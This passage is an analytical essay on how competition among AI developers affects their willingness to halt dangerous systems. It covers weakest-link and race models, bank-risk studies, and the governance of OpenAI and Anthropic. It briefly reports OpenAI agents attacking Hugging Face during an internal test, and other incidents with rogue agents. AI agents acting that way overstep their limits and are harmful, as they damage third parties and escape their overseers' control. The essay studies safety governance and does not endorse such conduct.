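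The blog also complains that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising. The September essay came ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and the November one came 11 days after the company's shares started trading. But Anthropic also published its prospectus and released two more models that autumn. About three-quarters of the days between 1 September and 30 November were within 11 days of one of these events, so the timing is very weak evidence.

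An announcement can be good marketing and still be true, and Amodei's theory also requires publicity, because recruits can't reward a practice they have never heard of. The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when caution is expensive or nobody is watching. If it is mostly marketing, Anthropic should stop mainly when it has little to lose by stopping, and an unverified pause should help its reputation as much as a verified one. If Amodei is right, expensive practices should attract recruits even when other companies offer higher pay, and rivals should copy even the expensive parts.

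Anthropic's treatment of Mythos counts slightly against the marketing explanation. The company held the model back from February to June, and Amodei estimated in October that it had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. But Anthropic also got plenty of attention by telling the public in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

Mowshowitz could be right whichever of these accounts is true, so data on hiring and sales can't settle his objection. To test it, outside evaluators would have to check whether safeguards across the industry are catching up with what the models can do.

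A researcher could offer purchasing managers pairs of contracts that differ in price, accident rate, availability and the supplier's duty to stop after a warning. Their choices would show how much extra they would pay for each of the other terms. But Tylenol's customers were poor at predicting their own behaviour after the poisonings, so real spending would be more convincing. If customers reward willingness to stop, Alder should have more of their business after a stop than before, since a return to its old share would show only that they had forgiven it.

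## How the least cautious actor and the number of rivals affect the outcome

Customers and staff who reward caution can raise developers' average willingness to shut down their systems, but the average hardly matters if any one running system can harm everybody. A single developer that carries on after a warning can then undo the benefit of every rival's shutdown, even if it has only a handful of customers. Competition can therefore be dangerous even when it doesn't drive cautious developers out of the market. It is less clear that adding rivals increases the danger. Most models of an AI race imply that it does, but one implies the reverse, and research on banks is divided.

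### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine into a result for a whole community. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with a city's defences. If everyone works on one wall, the city's safety may depend on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over its lowest point, safety depends on the minimum effort, which is the weakest-link rule. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the maximum effort, which is the best-shot rule.

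Alder and Birch's dosing systems follow the sum rule, because each system can hurt only patients in its own hospitals. When Alder switches its system off, its patients are safe from the fault whatever Birch does.

Now suppose that both firms sell general-purpose models, and a warning shows that anyone can trick such models into explaining how to make a dangerous virus. If Alder withdraws its model, a terrorist can use Birch's, so Alder's withdrawal protects almost nobody unless Birch withdraws too. This dependence on the least cautious firm is called the weakest-link rule. If Alder stops after 90% of warnings, Birch stops after 10%, and they decide independently, both stop after only 9% of warnings.

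That figure stays at 9% whether Birch has half the market or 1% of it, so the gradual shift in market share calculated earlier doesn't affect it. A takeover would raise it to 10% if both systems came under Birch's policy, or to 90% if they came under Alder's. For a weakest-link danger, who enters and leaves the market therefore matters more than sales, and the only developers that count are those whose models can do the harm in question.

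A danger that threatens everyone doesn't necessarily follow the weakest-link rule. Suppose three systems are running and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a worldwide disaster. If one developer stops, the total risk falls from about 3% to about 2%, so each stop helps even if the others continue. The weakest-link rule does apply if there is a 10% chance that the warning is right and, if it is right, any running system will cause the disaster. The risk is then 10% whether one system is running or three, so it falls only if all three developers stop.

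The weakest-link rule therefore fits best when all the systems share a flaw, or when someone who wants to cause harm can use whichever system is still on. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an intermediate case. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful supplier, but if another developer had switched off its own agents that week, fewer systems would have been able to attack anyone.

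### How often everyone stops

Under the weakest-link rule, which requires every developer to stop, even a group of cautious developers often fails. If each one independently has a 10% chance of carrying on after a warning, all of them stop in 73% of cases with three developers, 59% with five and 35% with ten. For all ten to stop in 90% of cases, each could have only about a 1% chance of carrying on.

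Adding careful developers can lower the chance that everyone stops, even while it raises the average willingness to stop. If seven developers that each stop 95% of the time join the original three, the average rises from 90% to 93.5%, but the chance that all of them stop falls from 73% to 51%.

Real developers don't decide independently, because they read the same research and can see some of what their rivals do. The table below compares independent decisions with two alternatives. In one, all the developers follow a single shared assessment half the time. In the other, a developer that planned to carry on changes its mind 80% of the time after talking to its rivals.

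| Developers | Independent | Shared assessment half the time | Holdouts reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 81% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Developers who share an assessment also share its mistakes. All ten would carry on after 5% of warnings, which would almost never happen if they decided independently. This makes little difference for a weakest-link danger, since one developer carrying on would be enough to cause the harm. For the dosing systems, it would replace many small accidents with a few very large ones.

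Imitation can also spread carelessness, as it seemed to in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment. Suppose that when at least one of ten developers carries on, each developer that would otherwise have stopped copies it half of the time. The chance that all ten stop is still 35%, but in the remaining cases the average number that carry on rises from about 1.5 to nearly 6.

Hirshleifer drew a more hopeful conclusion. People contribute too little to a shared good when they can rely on others' efforts, but under the weakest-link rule they can't, because anyone who does less lowers the result for everybody. He thought this helps explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, report experiments that strongly confirm his predictions about all three rules.

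Unlike a villager working on a flood wall, an AI developer that keeps selling after all its rivals have shut down their systems may win their customers. Hirshleifer's rule covers the benefit of joint effort, but not this profit from being the only one to shirk.

Varian finds that adding people to a weakest-link system does not change its reliability if everyone has the same costs and benefits. If costs vary, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. Ten developers with equally good reasons to stop could therefore be safer than three that include one nearly bankrupt firm.

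### The holdout may simply be wrong

Even a careful developer may carry on alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but estimate it with some error. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the group. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone is optimistic enough to do something harmful, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

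Let the true value of carrying on after a warning be $V$, and let each of $N$ developers estimate it with an independent random error whose cumulative distribution function is $F$. Each one carries on if its estimate is positive. If $V$ is negative, the chance that at least one carries on is

$$1-F(-V)^N$$

Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and that $V=-1$. A single developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly estimating that $V$ is positive. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. The average of ten estimates would be much more accurate than a single estimate, but the highest of the ten is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

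Selection plays no part here, since all the developers have the same motives and policy. If one of ten carries on, bad luck in estimation would explain it just as well as recklessness produced by competition. The remedy also differs, because a fine doesn't correct an honest mistake, but showing the developer its rivals' test results might. Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence, and that sharing it can itself be dangerous.

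They also suggest that a developer could, without talking to anyone, ask what it would believe if it learned that everyone else had decided to stop, since its decision matters only in that case. In their example, an action is as likely to be good as bad before anyone looks into it, and estimates again have errors with a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone should go ahead if the estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

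A developer that keeps running its system when all the others shut theirs down may be right. In the earlier example, only one warning in twenty was real, so a developer that ignored a warning was usually right. Giving every developer the power to halt the whole industry would cause too many shutdowns. If each of ten developers independently saw danger in 10% of harmless cases, at least one would halt the industry in about 65% of them.

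The curse is worst for actions that nobody can undo. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly believing that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't be undone either. After a warning, the developer can withdraw its own service, but it can't recall the copies other people have, and those keep running.

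Publishing a model's weights also increases the number of actors who would have to agree to stop, from perhaps three developers to everyone with a copy and suitable hardware. An analyst should look at decisions to release weights separately from decisions to keep a service running, because a developer that wrongly keeps its service running for a week can still shut it down the following week.

### Why adding teams makes a race riskier

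Unlike the analysis so far, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets a developer's probability of carrying on depend on how many rivals it has. In its model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each draws a capability at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

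Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to each loser, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, so this model doesn't follow the weakest-link rule, although a team can win by cutting precautions.

Suppose that no team knows its own or anyone else's capability. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing to an equally safe rival. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability $1/n$. In equilibrium the gain $\varepsilon se/\mu$ equals the cost $\varepsilon/n$, so

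$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. An extra team makes every other team less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about its own precautions. But cutting them still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

Reducing enmity lowers the risk a lot. If $e$ is 0.5, the risk with five teams falls from 80% to 60%, and with two teams there is no risk.

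Adding teams can lower the risk rather than raise it when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. The risk falls when capability counts for much more than risk-taking. With $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, but with $\mu=1$ the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

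Information about rivals can also increase the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if everyone's capability becomes public, because a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh, however, found that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond when a rival speeds up, which is closer to how AI developers behave.

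### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so the industry reaches AGI sooner and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

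When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $100 billion, and that the winner earns $100 billion if there is no disaster. Even the winner would then lose $20 billion on average.

If three equal firms race, each can expect to lose about $47 billion. But if one withdraws while the others carry on, it can expect to lose $60 billion, because a disaster would hit it anyway. All three would be better off if they all stopped. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

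The example assumes that one firm's withdrawal doesn't reduce the risk. If withdrawing cut the risk from 60% to below about 47%, it would be the better choice. Two other models seem to contradict each other because they differ on this assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that firms race in more circumstances as a catastrophe becomes more damaging, because waiting doesn't protect them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk makes racing irrational, because a leader that pauses lowers its own risk.

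Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that how limiting developers' computing power affects safety depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also raise the risk of disaster if there are more firms than the critical number, but lower it if there are fewer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few developers, though nobody has measured the critical number.

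They also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that this response depends on the number of firms. In his model, every surviving firm keeps some value, and the winner gets a prize on top of it. If one of two equal firms slows down slightly, the other slows down too, whatever the size of the prize. With three firms, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times the value each surviving firm keeps, and with four firms, only if it is more than eight times that value.

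### A model in which two rivals are the worst case

Gan also estimates how the number of firms changes the length of the race. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, he assumes that a new firm brings its own computing power. His race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human scientists in every field.

In the model, three firms complete this stage in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Two firms would take about 28 months with a 53% risk, and four would take less than 15 months with an 81% risk. If a rule held all three firms to the speed that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months with a 6% risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario Gan used to set up the model, so the differences between these cases are more informative than the absolute figures.

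Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the AGI paper, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. His model follows the weakest-link rule. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and a player with looser limits is more likely to win. If the loosest limits cross an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

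A player with tighter limits than another gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its limits. In equilibrium, all players choose the same limits, which depend only on the player that most wants to win. This is the most extreme form of adaptation, because the cautious players behave exactly like the least cautious one without first losing any market share.

Extra players reduce the danger. In one of Polborn's examples, where players value winning a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, the risk falls from 6.7% with two players to 6.1% with three and about 3% with ten. If looser limits gave a much bigger advantage, the risk with two players would be 42%.

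| Risk of disaster in the example | Two rivals | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 50% | 67% |
| Gan | 53% | 75% |
| Polborn | 6.7% | 6.1% |

The two models disagree mainly because a careless player risks different things in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness matters only if the team wins, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its limits further than the others takes on the full risk to itself, however many rivals it has. With more rivals, loosening its limits slightly is also less likely to change whether it wins.

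The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that if two competitors race and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, disaster must be certain for each side to prefer pausing regardless of what the other does. If the loser's AI can cause one too, mutual pausing can be the only equilibrium in more cases.

Polborn's hopeful result probably doesn't apply to real AI developers. The players in his model all know the same odds of catastrophe, but real developers disagree about them, and the most optimistic of ten developers is likely to be further from the truth than the more optimistic of two. With more rivals, each might have less to gain from taking a risk, but it would be more likely that one of them thought there was no risk.

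In Gan's model, if every firm immediately publishes its discoveries about how to make AI more capable, no firm can get ahead, and all of them slow to the speed that is best for them as a group. Gan notes that in practice firms publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing helps foreign competitors. The model also doesn't cover people who would misuse what firms publish, so it is weak support for releasing the weights of a dangerous AI system.

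### What banks suggest about competition and risk

Economists have studied a similar question in banking for decades. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that competition makes banks take more risk because it leaves them less to lose. A bank with little competition can expect large future profits, which it would lose if it failed.

Suppose a strategy earns a bank $10 million nine times in ten and otherwise bankrupts it, for an average gain of $9 million. A bank whose future profits are worth $200 million would lose $20 million of them on average, which is more than the gain, so it refuses. A bank whose future profits are worth $50 million would lose $5 million on average, so it accepts. In Keeley's data on large American banks, those with more market power held more capital, and investors demanded less interest on their uninsured deposits, which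 suggests that these banks were less likely to fail.

Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) pointed out in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that this leaves out the borrowers. Banks with little competition charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger risks to pay it, so more loans go bad. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006) then found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure.

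Both effects can occur at once. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) noted in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* that cheaper loans also reduce a bank's income from borrowers who do repay, leaving it less to absorb losses. In their model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can reduce the risk of failure, while adding them to an already competitive market raises it.

The number of banks is a poor measure of how hard they compete. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) studied 69 countries and found fewer banking crises where a few banks held most of the assets. But it also found fewer crises where the rules made it easier to open a bank and compete.

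Keeley's mechanism applies more easily to AI than Boyd and De Nicolò's. A developer with a valuable business has more to lose from an accident, much as firms still have something to gain from a safe outcome when there are fewer of them than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical number. Boyd and De Nicolò's mechanism depends on lending, which AI developers don't do, although high prices from one dominant developer might push customers towards cheaper and less careful suppliers.

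A bank that takes big risks mainly endangers itself, its creditors and whoever rescues it, though in 2008 the damage spread much further. Banking therefore provides evidence about how competition affects each firm's willingness to take risks, but little about a danger that any one firm can impose on everyone.

### The case against leaving it to one developer

If fewer developers are safer, a single one might seem best. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of carrying on after a warning, a single developer would stop after 90% of warnings, while three would all stop after 73%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some circumstances.

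But if the only developer judges badly, it has no competitor to expose its mistake. If Birch is the one left, it stops after 10% of warnings. Even a cautious developer can't respond to a danger it hasn't noticed, and a sole developer has nobody else's tests to compare with its own. Finding a danger is closer to the best-shot rule, since one good test is enough if its results reach everyone.

Suppose each developer has an independent 60% chance of detecting a real danger, any developer that detects it warns all the others, and each then has an independent 10% chance of carrying on anyway. The results are as follows.

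| Developers | Somebody detects the danger | All stop once warned | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 59% | 58% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 35% | 35% |

With these invented numbers, three developers are safer than one, and ten are much less safe than either. Three are safer than one only because they share the warning. If each had to detect the danger itself, all three would stop only 16% of the time.

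Outside testers could provide some of the same benefit without adding another developer to the race. If they had an independent 60% chance of detecting the danger, a single developer that listened to them would stop in 76% of cases. If the developer ignored them, they would make no difference, and its customers would have no other supplier.

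## Who keeps the power to order a stop inside a developer

Outside testers can warn a developer, but somebody inside it has to order the stop. That person may be replaced by someone less careful, even if the firm never loses a customer. If Alder replaced a chief executive who orders a stop after nine warnings in ten with one who does so after one in ten, caution in its market would fall as much as if Birch had bought Alder. At OpenAI and Anthropic, several people who wanted more caution have left, but the executives who paused training in 2026 kept their jobs.

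When a firm's policy changes because it has a new chief executive, the change counts as adaptation in the Price equation, because the firm is the same. Among the firm's managers, however, the change is selection, so a promise that rivals will pause too would do little to undo it.

### Hiring, leaving and promotion

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described one way this can happen in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organisations whose goals resemble their own (attraction), organisations hire those who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). The staff become more alike, and Schneider warned that the organisation may then fail to adapt when its surroundings change. Schneider, Smith and colleagues later compared about 13,000 managers at 142 organisations in *Personality and Organizations* (1998), and found that managers in the same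 organisation had more similar personalities than chance would explain. The comparison can't show whether they were already similar when they joined or became so afterwards.

Suppose half of Alder's researchers are cautious. Each year, 20% of the cautious researchers leave, compared with 10% of the others. Even if half of recruits are cautious, the cautious share of the staff falls to 41% in five years. If only 30% of recruits are cautious, because Alder now has a reputation for rushing, the share falls to 30%.

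The same process can make a firm more careful. Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), and others who shared their worries followed. But such moves don't necessarily make the industry safer. If Birch's only cautious executive joins Alder, the industry has as many cautious executives as before, but Birch has lost the one person who might have ordered a stop, which makes everyone less safe under the weakest-link rule.

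Promotion can favour risk-takers even when the board behaves sensibly. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models a board that can't observe its managers' ability, so it judges them on results. Overconfident managers choose riskier projects, which makes their results vary more, so the best result among several candidates is likely to belong to one of them. Some overconfidence benefits the firm in this model, because a risk-averse chief executive turns down too many good projects. However, the board dismisses chief executives who are far too confident, so the most reckless person doesn't necessarily stay at the top.

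For example, suppose ten managers at Alder each run a product that gets one warning a year, and one warning in twenty is real. Nine of them stop at every warning and the tenth never does, so the tenth sells more in any year without an accident. After three years, there is an 86% chance that the tenth manager has had no accident and has the best sales record. If Alder promotes on sales alone, it will probably end up run by the manager who never stops, even though 90% of its managers stop at every warning.

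Using a model, two laboratory experiments and a Wall Street Journal survey of professional forecasters, Denrell and Fang found in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a spectacular success can be a sign of poor judgement. People who correctly predicted extreme events tended to be worse forecasters overall, because those who often make extreme predictions are occasionally right. A board that promotes an executive for releasing a hit product against everyone's advice may therefore be rewarding poor judgement. To tell, it would need to look at the executive's other decisions, including the releases that went badly.

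### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. Four of the six directors voted him out: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

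Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Others were loyal to Altman, or thought the board had explained itself badly. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

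The people involved still disagree about why the board removed Altman. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid". Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information and misinformed the board about safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. But Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for two days, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

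OpenAI's directors had the legal power to replace the chief executive, but they could not use it against the wishes of the staff and the main investor. Nobody had ordered the company to pause training or withdraw a model, so this was not a failed shutdown. A stop would still need many of the same people's cooperation, because engineers have to carry it out and can leave for a rival if they object. But employees who refuse to lose a popular boss might accept a two-week pause, especially if the board shows them the warning that prompted it.

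In the same month, Amodei rejected a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, Observer reports. If he had accepted, one group of leaders would have decided for both companies whether to stop.

### People who left, and their successors

Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team and put John Schulman, one of its co-founders, in charge of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic three months later.

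Those departures in 2024 look like Schneider's attrition, but Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for restraint. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter published in July, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd". Altman called Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

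Until May 2024, OpenAI also used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the condition and said it would not take anyone's shares. Because of these agreements, resignations are a poor record of what employees thought, at least before May 2024.

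Dismissals are harder still to interpret. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He says he was fired in large part because of a memo he sent the board about weak security, but OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, though other employees with similar concerns have probably formed an opinion.

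Anthropic has lost people too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had seen how hard it was for the organisation to let its values govern its actions. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His departure therefore removed a cautious person from the work that a pause would interrupt. There seems to be no public record of who took over his work.

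Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Fortune (2026). Axios names one of them as Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, and still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. So at least one senior employee said publicly that development was moving too fast and still had his job two months later.

### Anthropic's pledge and its voting rights

Until February 2026, a cautious Anthropic employee could cite the company's unconditional pledge to pause. Without that pledge, an employee who wants a pause has to persuade the company's leaders that pausing makes sense even if competitors carry on, which is much harder.

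The same leaders who made Anthropic's pledge later dropped it, though they may not have changed their minds. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes the seven founders as still united five years after starting the company.

Amodei made a different promise in November, when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects on thezvi that Amodei doesn't explain how he would realise this or why he would then stop. This promise depends mainly on what Amodei and his colleagues believe, whereas other people could at least partly check the safeguards that the old pledge depended on.

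The share structure in Anthropic's S-1 divides formal power between several groups. The following table lists the main ones.

| Group | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | Don't elect the majority of the board |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Can't dismiss the chief executive directly |
| Employees, through a special class of shares | Vote on a few special matters | No general vote through these shares |
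| Holders of ordinary shares | 49.9% of votes on general matters | Can't outvote the founders |

Financial Express explains that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so four of them decide. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that this power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. A fall in the share price after a pause or an accident therefore can't weaken their control.

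The trust is the group that could act against the founders. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* makes clear that if the trust wanted a pause that Amodei opposed, it would have to work through the board. It might first have to replace directors, and the new board would then have to overrule or dismiss him. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman themselves, but he returned within days after they did so.

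Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, reads the filing as saying that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees' special votes come almost entirely from shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most votes may be less worried than other shareholders about what a pause would do to the share price. They may also be loyal to the founders who hired them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

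Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report republished by KSL. Neither is an AI researcher, but Novartis sometimes has to abandon a product after years of work, which may have given Narasimhan useful experience.

The trust is a weak safeguard against a careless chief executive. It would have to notice the problem and then win a confrontation with the founders, and there is no public record of it ever having tried. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they would also slow the removal of directors who ignored warnings.

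### Leaders who paused and kept their jobs

The cases of Altman and Amodei suggest that developers don't simply get rid of people who order stops. Both had held up work on frontier models, and OpenAI had also put off its first public share sale until 2027, with Altman citing safety, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on 30 November 2026 both men were still running their companies and arguing for limits on AI.

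This is good evidence that a leader can order a short pause and keep their job, but weaker evidence about anyone else. The founders' votes protect Amodei, and Altman's staff had shown in 2023 that they would leave with him. A safety researcher who asks for the same pause has no such protection. The pauses lasted only weeks, and nobody knows how long investors and staff would tolerate a stop that threatened the business.

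OpenAI and Anthropic have both strengthened the groups likely to argue for caution. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to compliance, monitoring and other safety work before the latest transfer of more than 100 staff. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that its spokesperson said could slow releases. More people at Anthropic will now be looking for danger, but joining a safety team doesn't give an engineer the authority to halt a training run.

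Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their leaders will go far enough on safety. In October, International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported that researchers wanted a bigger say on safety. On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who described debates at both companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

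The sources were anonymous and did not sign a joint statement, so their accounts don't show how common these views are. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September, and the people most worried about a model are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the report is evidence that many people who favour stopping have not left, although the attrition argument gives reason to worry that they would.

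One proposal in the debate Mills describes is to keep the most capable models for internal use. The decision to switch off such a model would then rest almost entirely with the developer, because customers can't stop using a model they never had, and a regulator that checks only released products may never see it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

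### Judging a particular developer

An analyst should first find out who can order a stop, and for which systems. In September 2024, OpenAI said that a committee of its board could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That power alone would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were running in an internal test. For an internal system, the analyst needs the name of someone who can halt it at any hour without calling a meeting.

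The person with the power to order a stop also needs to hear about the danger. WYSO reports that independent researchers found further incidents involving rogue OpenAI agents, and that the researchers say the company knew about them and kept quiet. A director or trustee who learns of an incident from the newspapers can't stop it in time, whatever power the company's rules provide. The analyst should therefore check whether warnings go straight to the person with authority or pass through managers responsible for the launch.

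The power to order a stop also depends on who can reverse it. If a safety officer halts a system and the chief executive can restart it an hour later, the company is about as willing to stop as its chief executive is. Requiring two people to agree to a restart would give the safety officer's caution more weight. People without formal power can matter too. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, though neither had the formal power to overrule it. It therefore also matters who could make a stop fail by leaving, withholding money or refusing to supply computers.

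What happened to the last person who tried to order a stop is better evidence of who has that power than the rules are, but a single case can mislead, as the dispute over Aschenbrenner shows. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could record everyone who asked for a stop, whether they got it, and what job they held two years later. They could then compare these people's careers with those of colleagues who had similar jobs and pay but never asked for a stop. They should include people whose warnings turned out to be false, because employees will give fewer warnings if the company rewards only correct ones.

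Pay can discourage warnings without anyone intending it. Suppose an engineer loses a $100,000 bonus if a model comes out after December, and only one warning in twenty points to a real problem. Nineteen times out of twenty, an engineer who delays the release over a warning loses the bonus to a false alarm. The company could still pay the bonus when a safety stop causes the delay, which would cost little compared with the delay itself.

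A delay that costs an employee a launch bonus doesn't necessarily reduce the value of an executive's shares. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for Amodei at the end of September, including some options. Anthropic's share price rose on the day he announced the six-week delay, making that holding worth about $3.6 billion more on paper, though the founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity.

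## Whether restraint costs a state its standing

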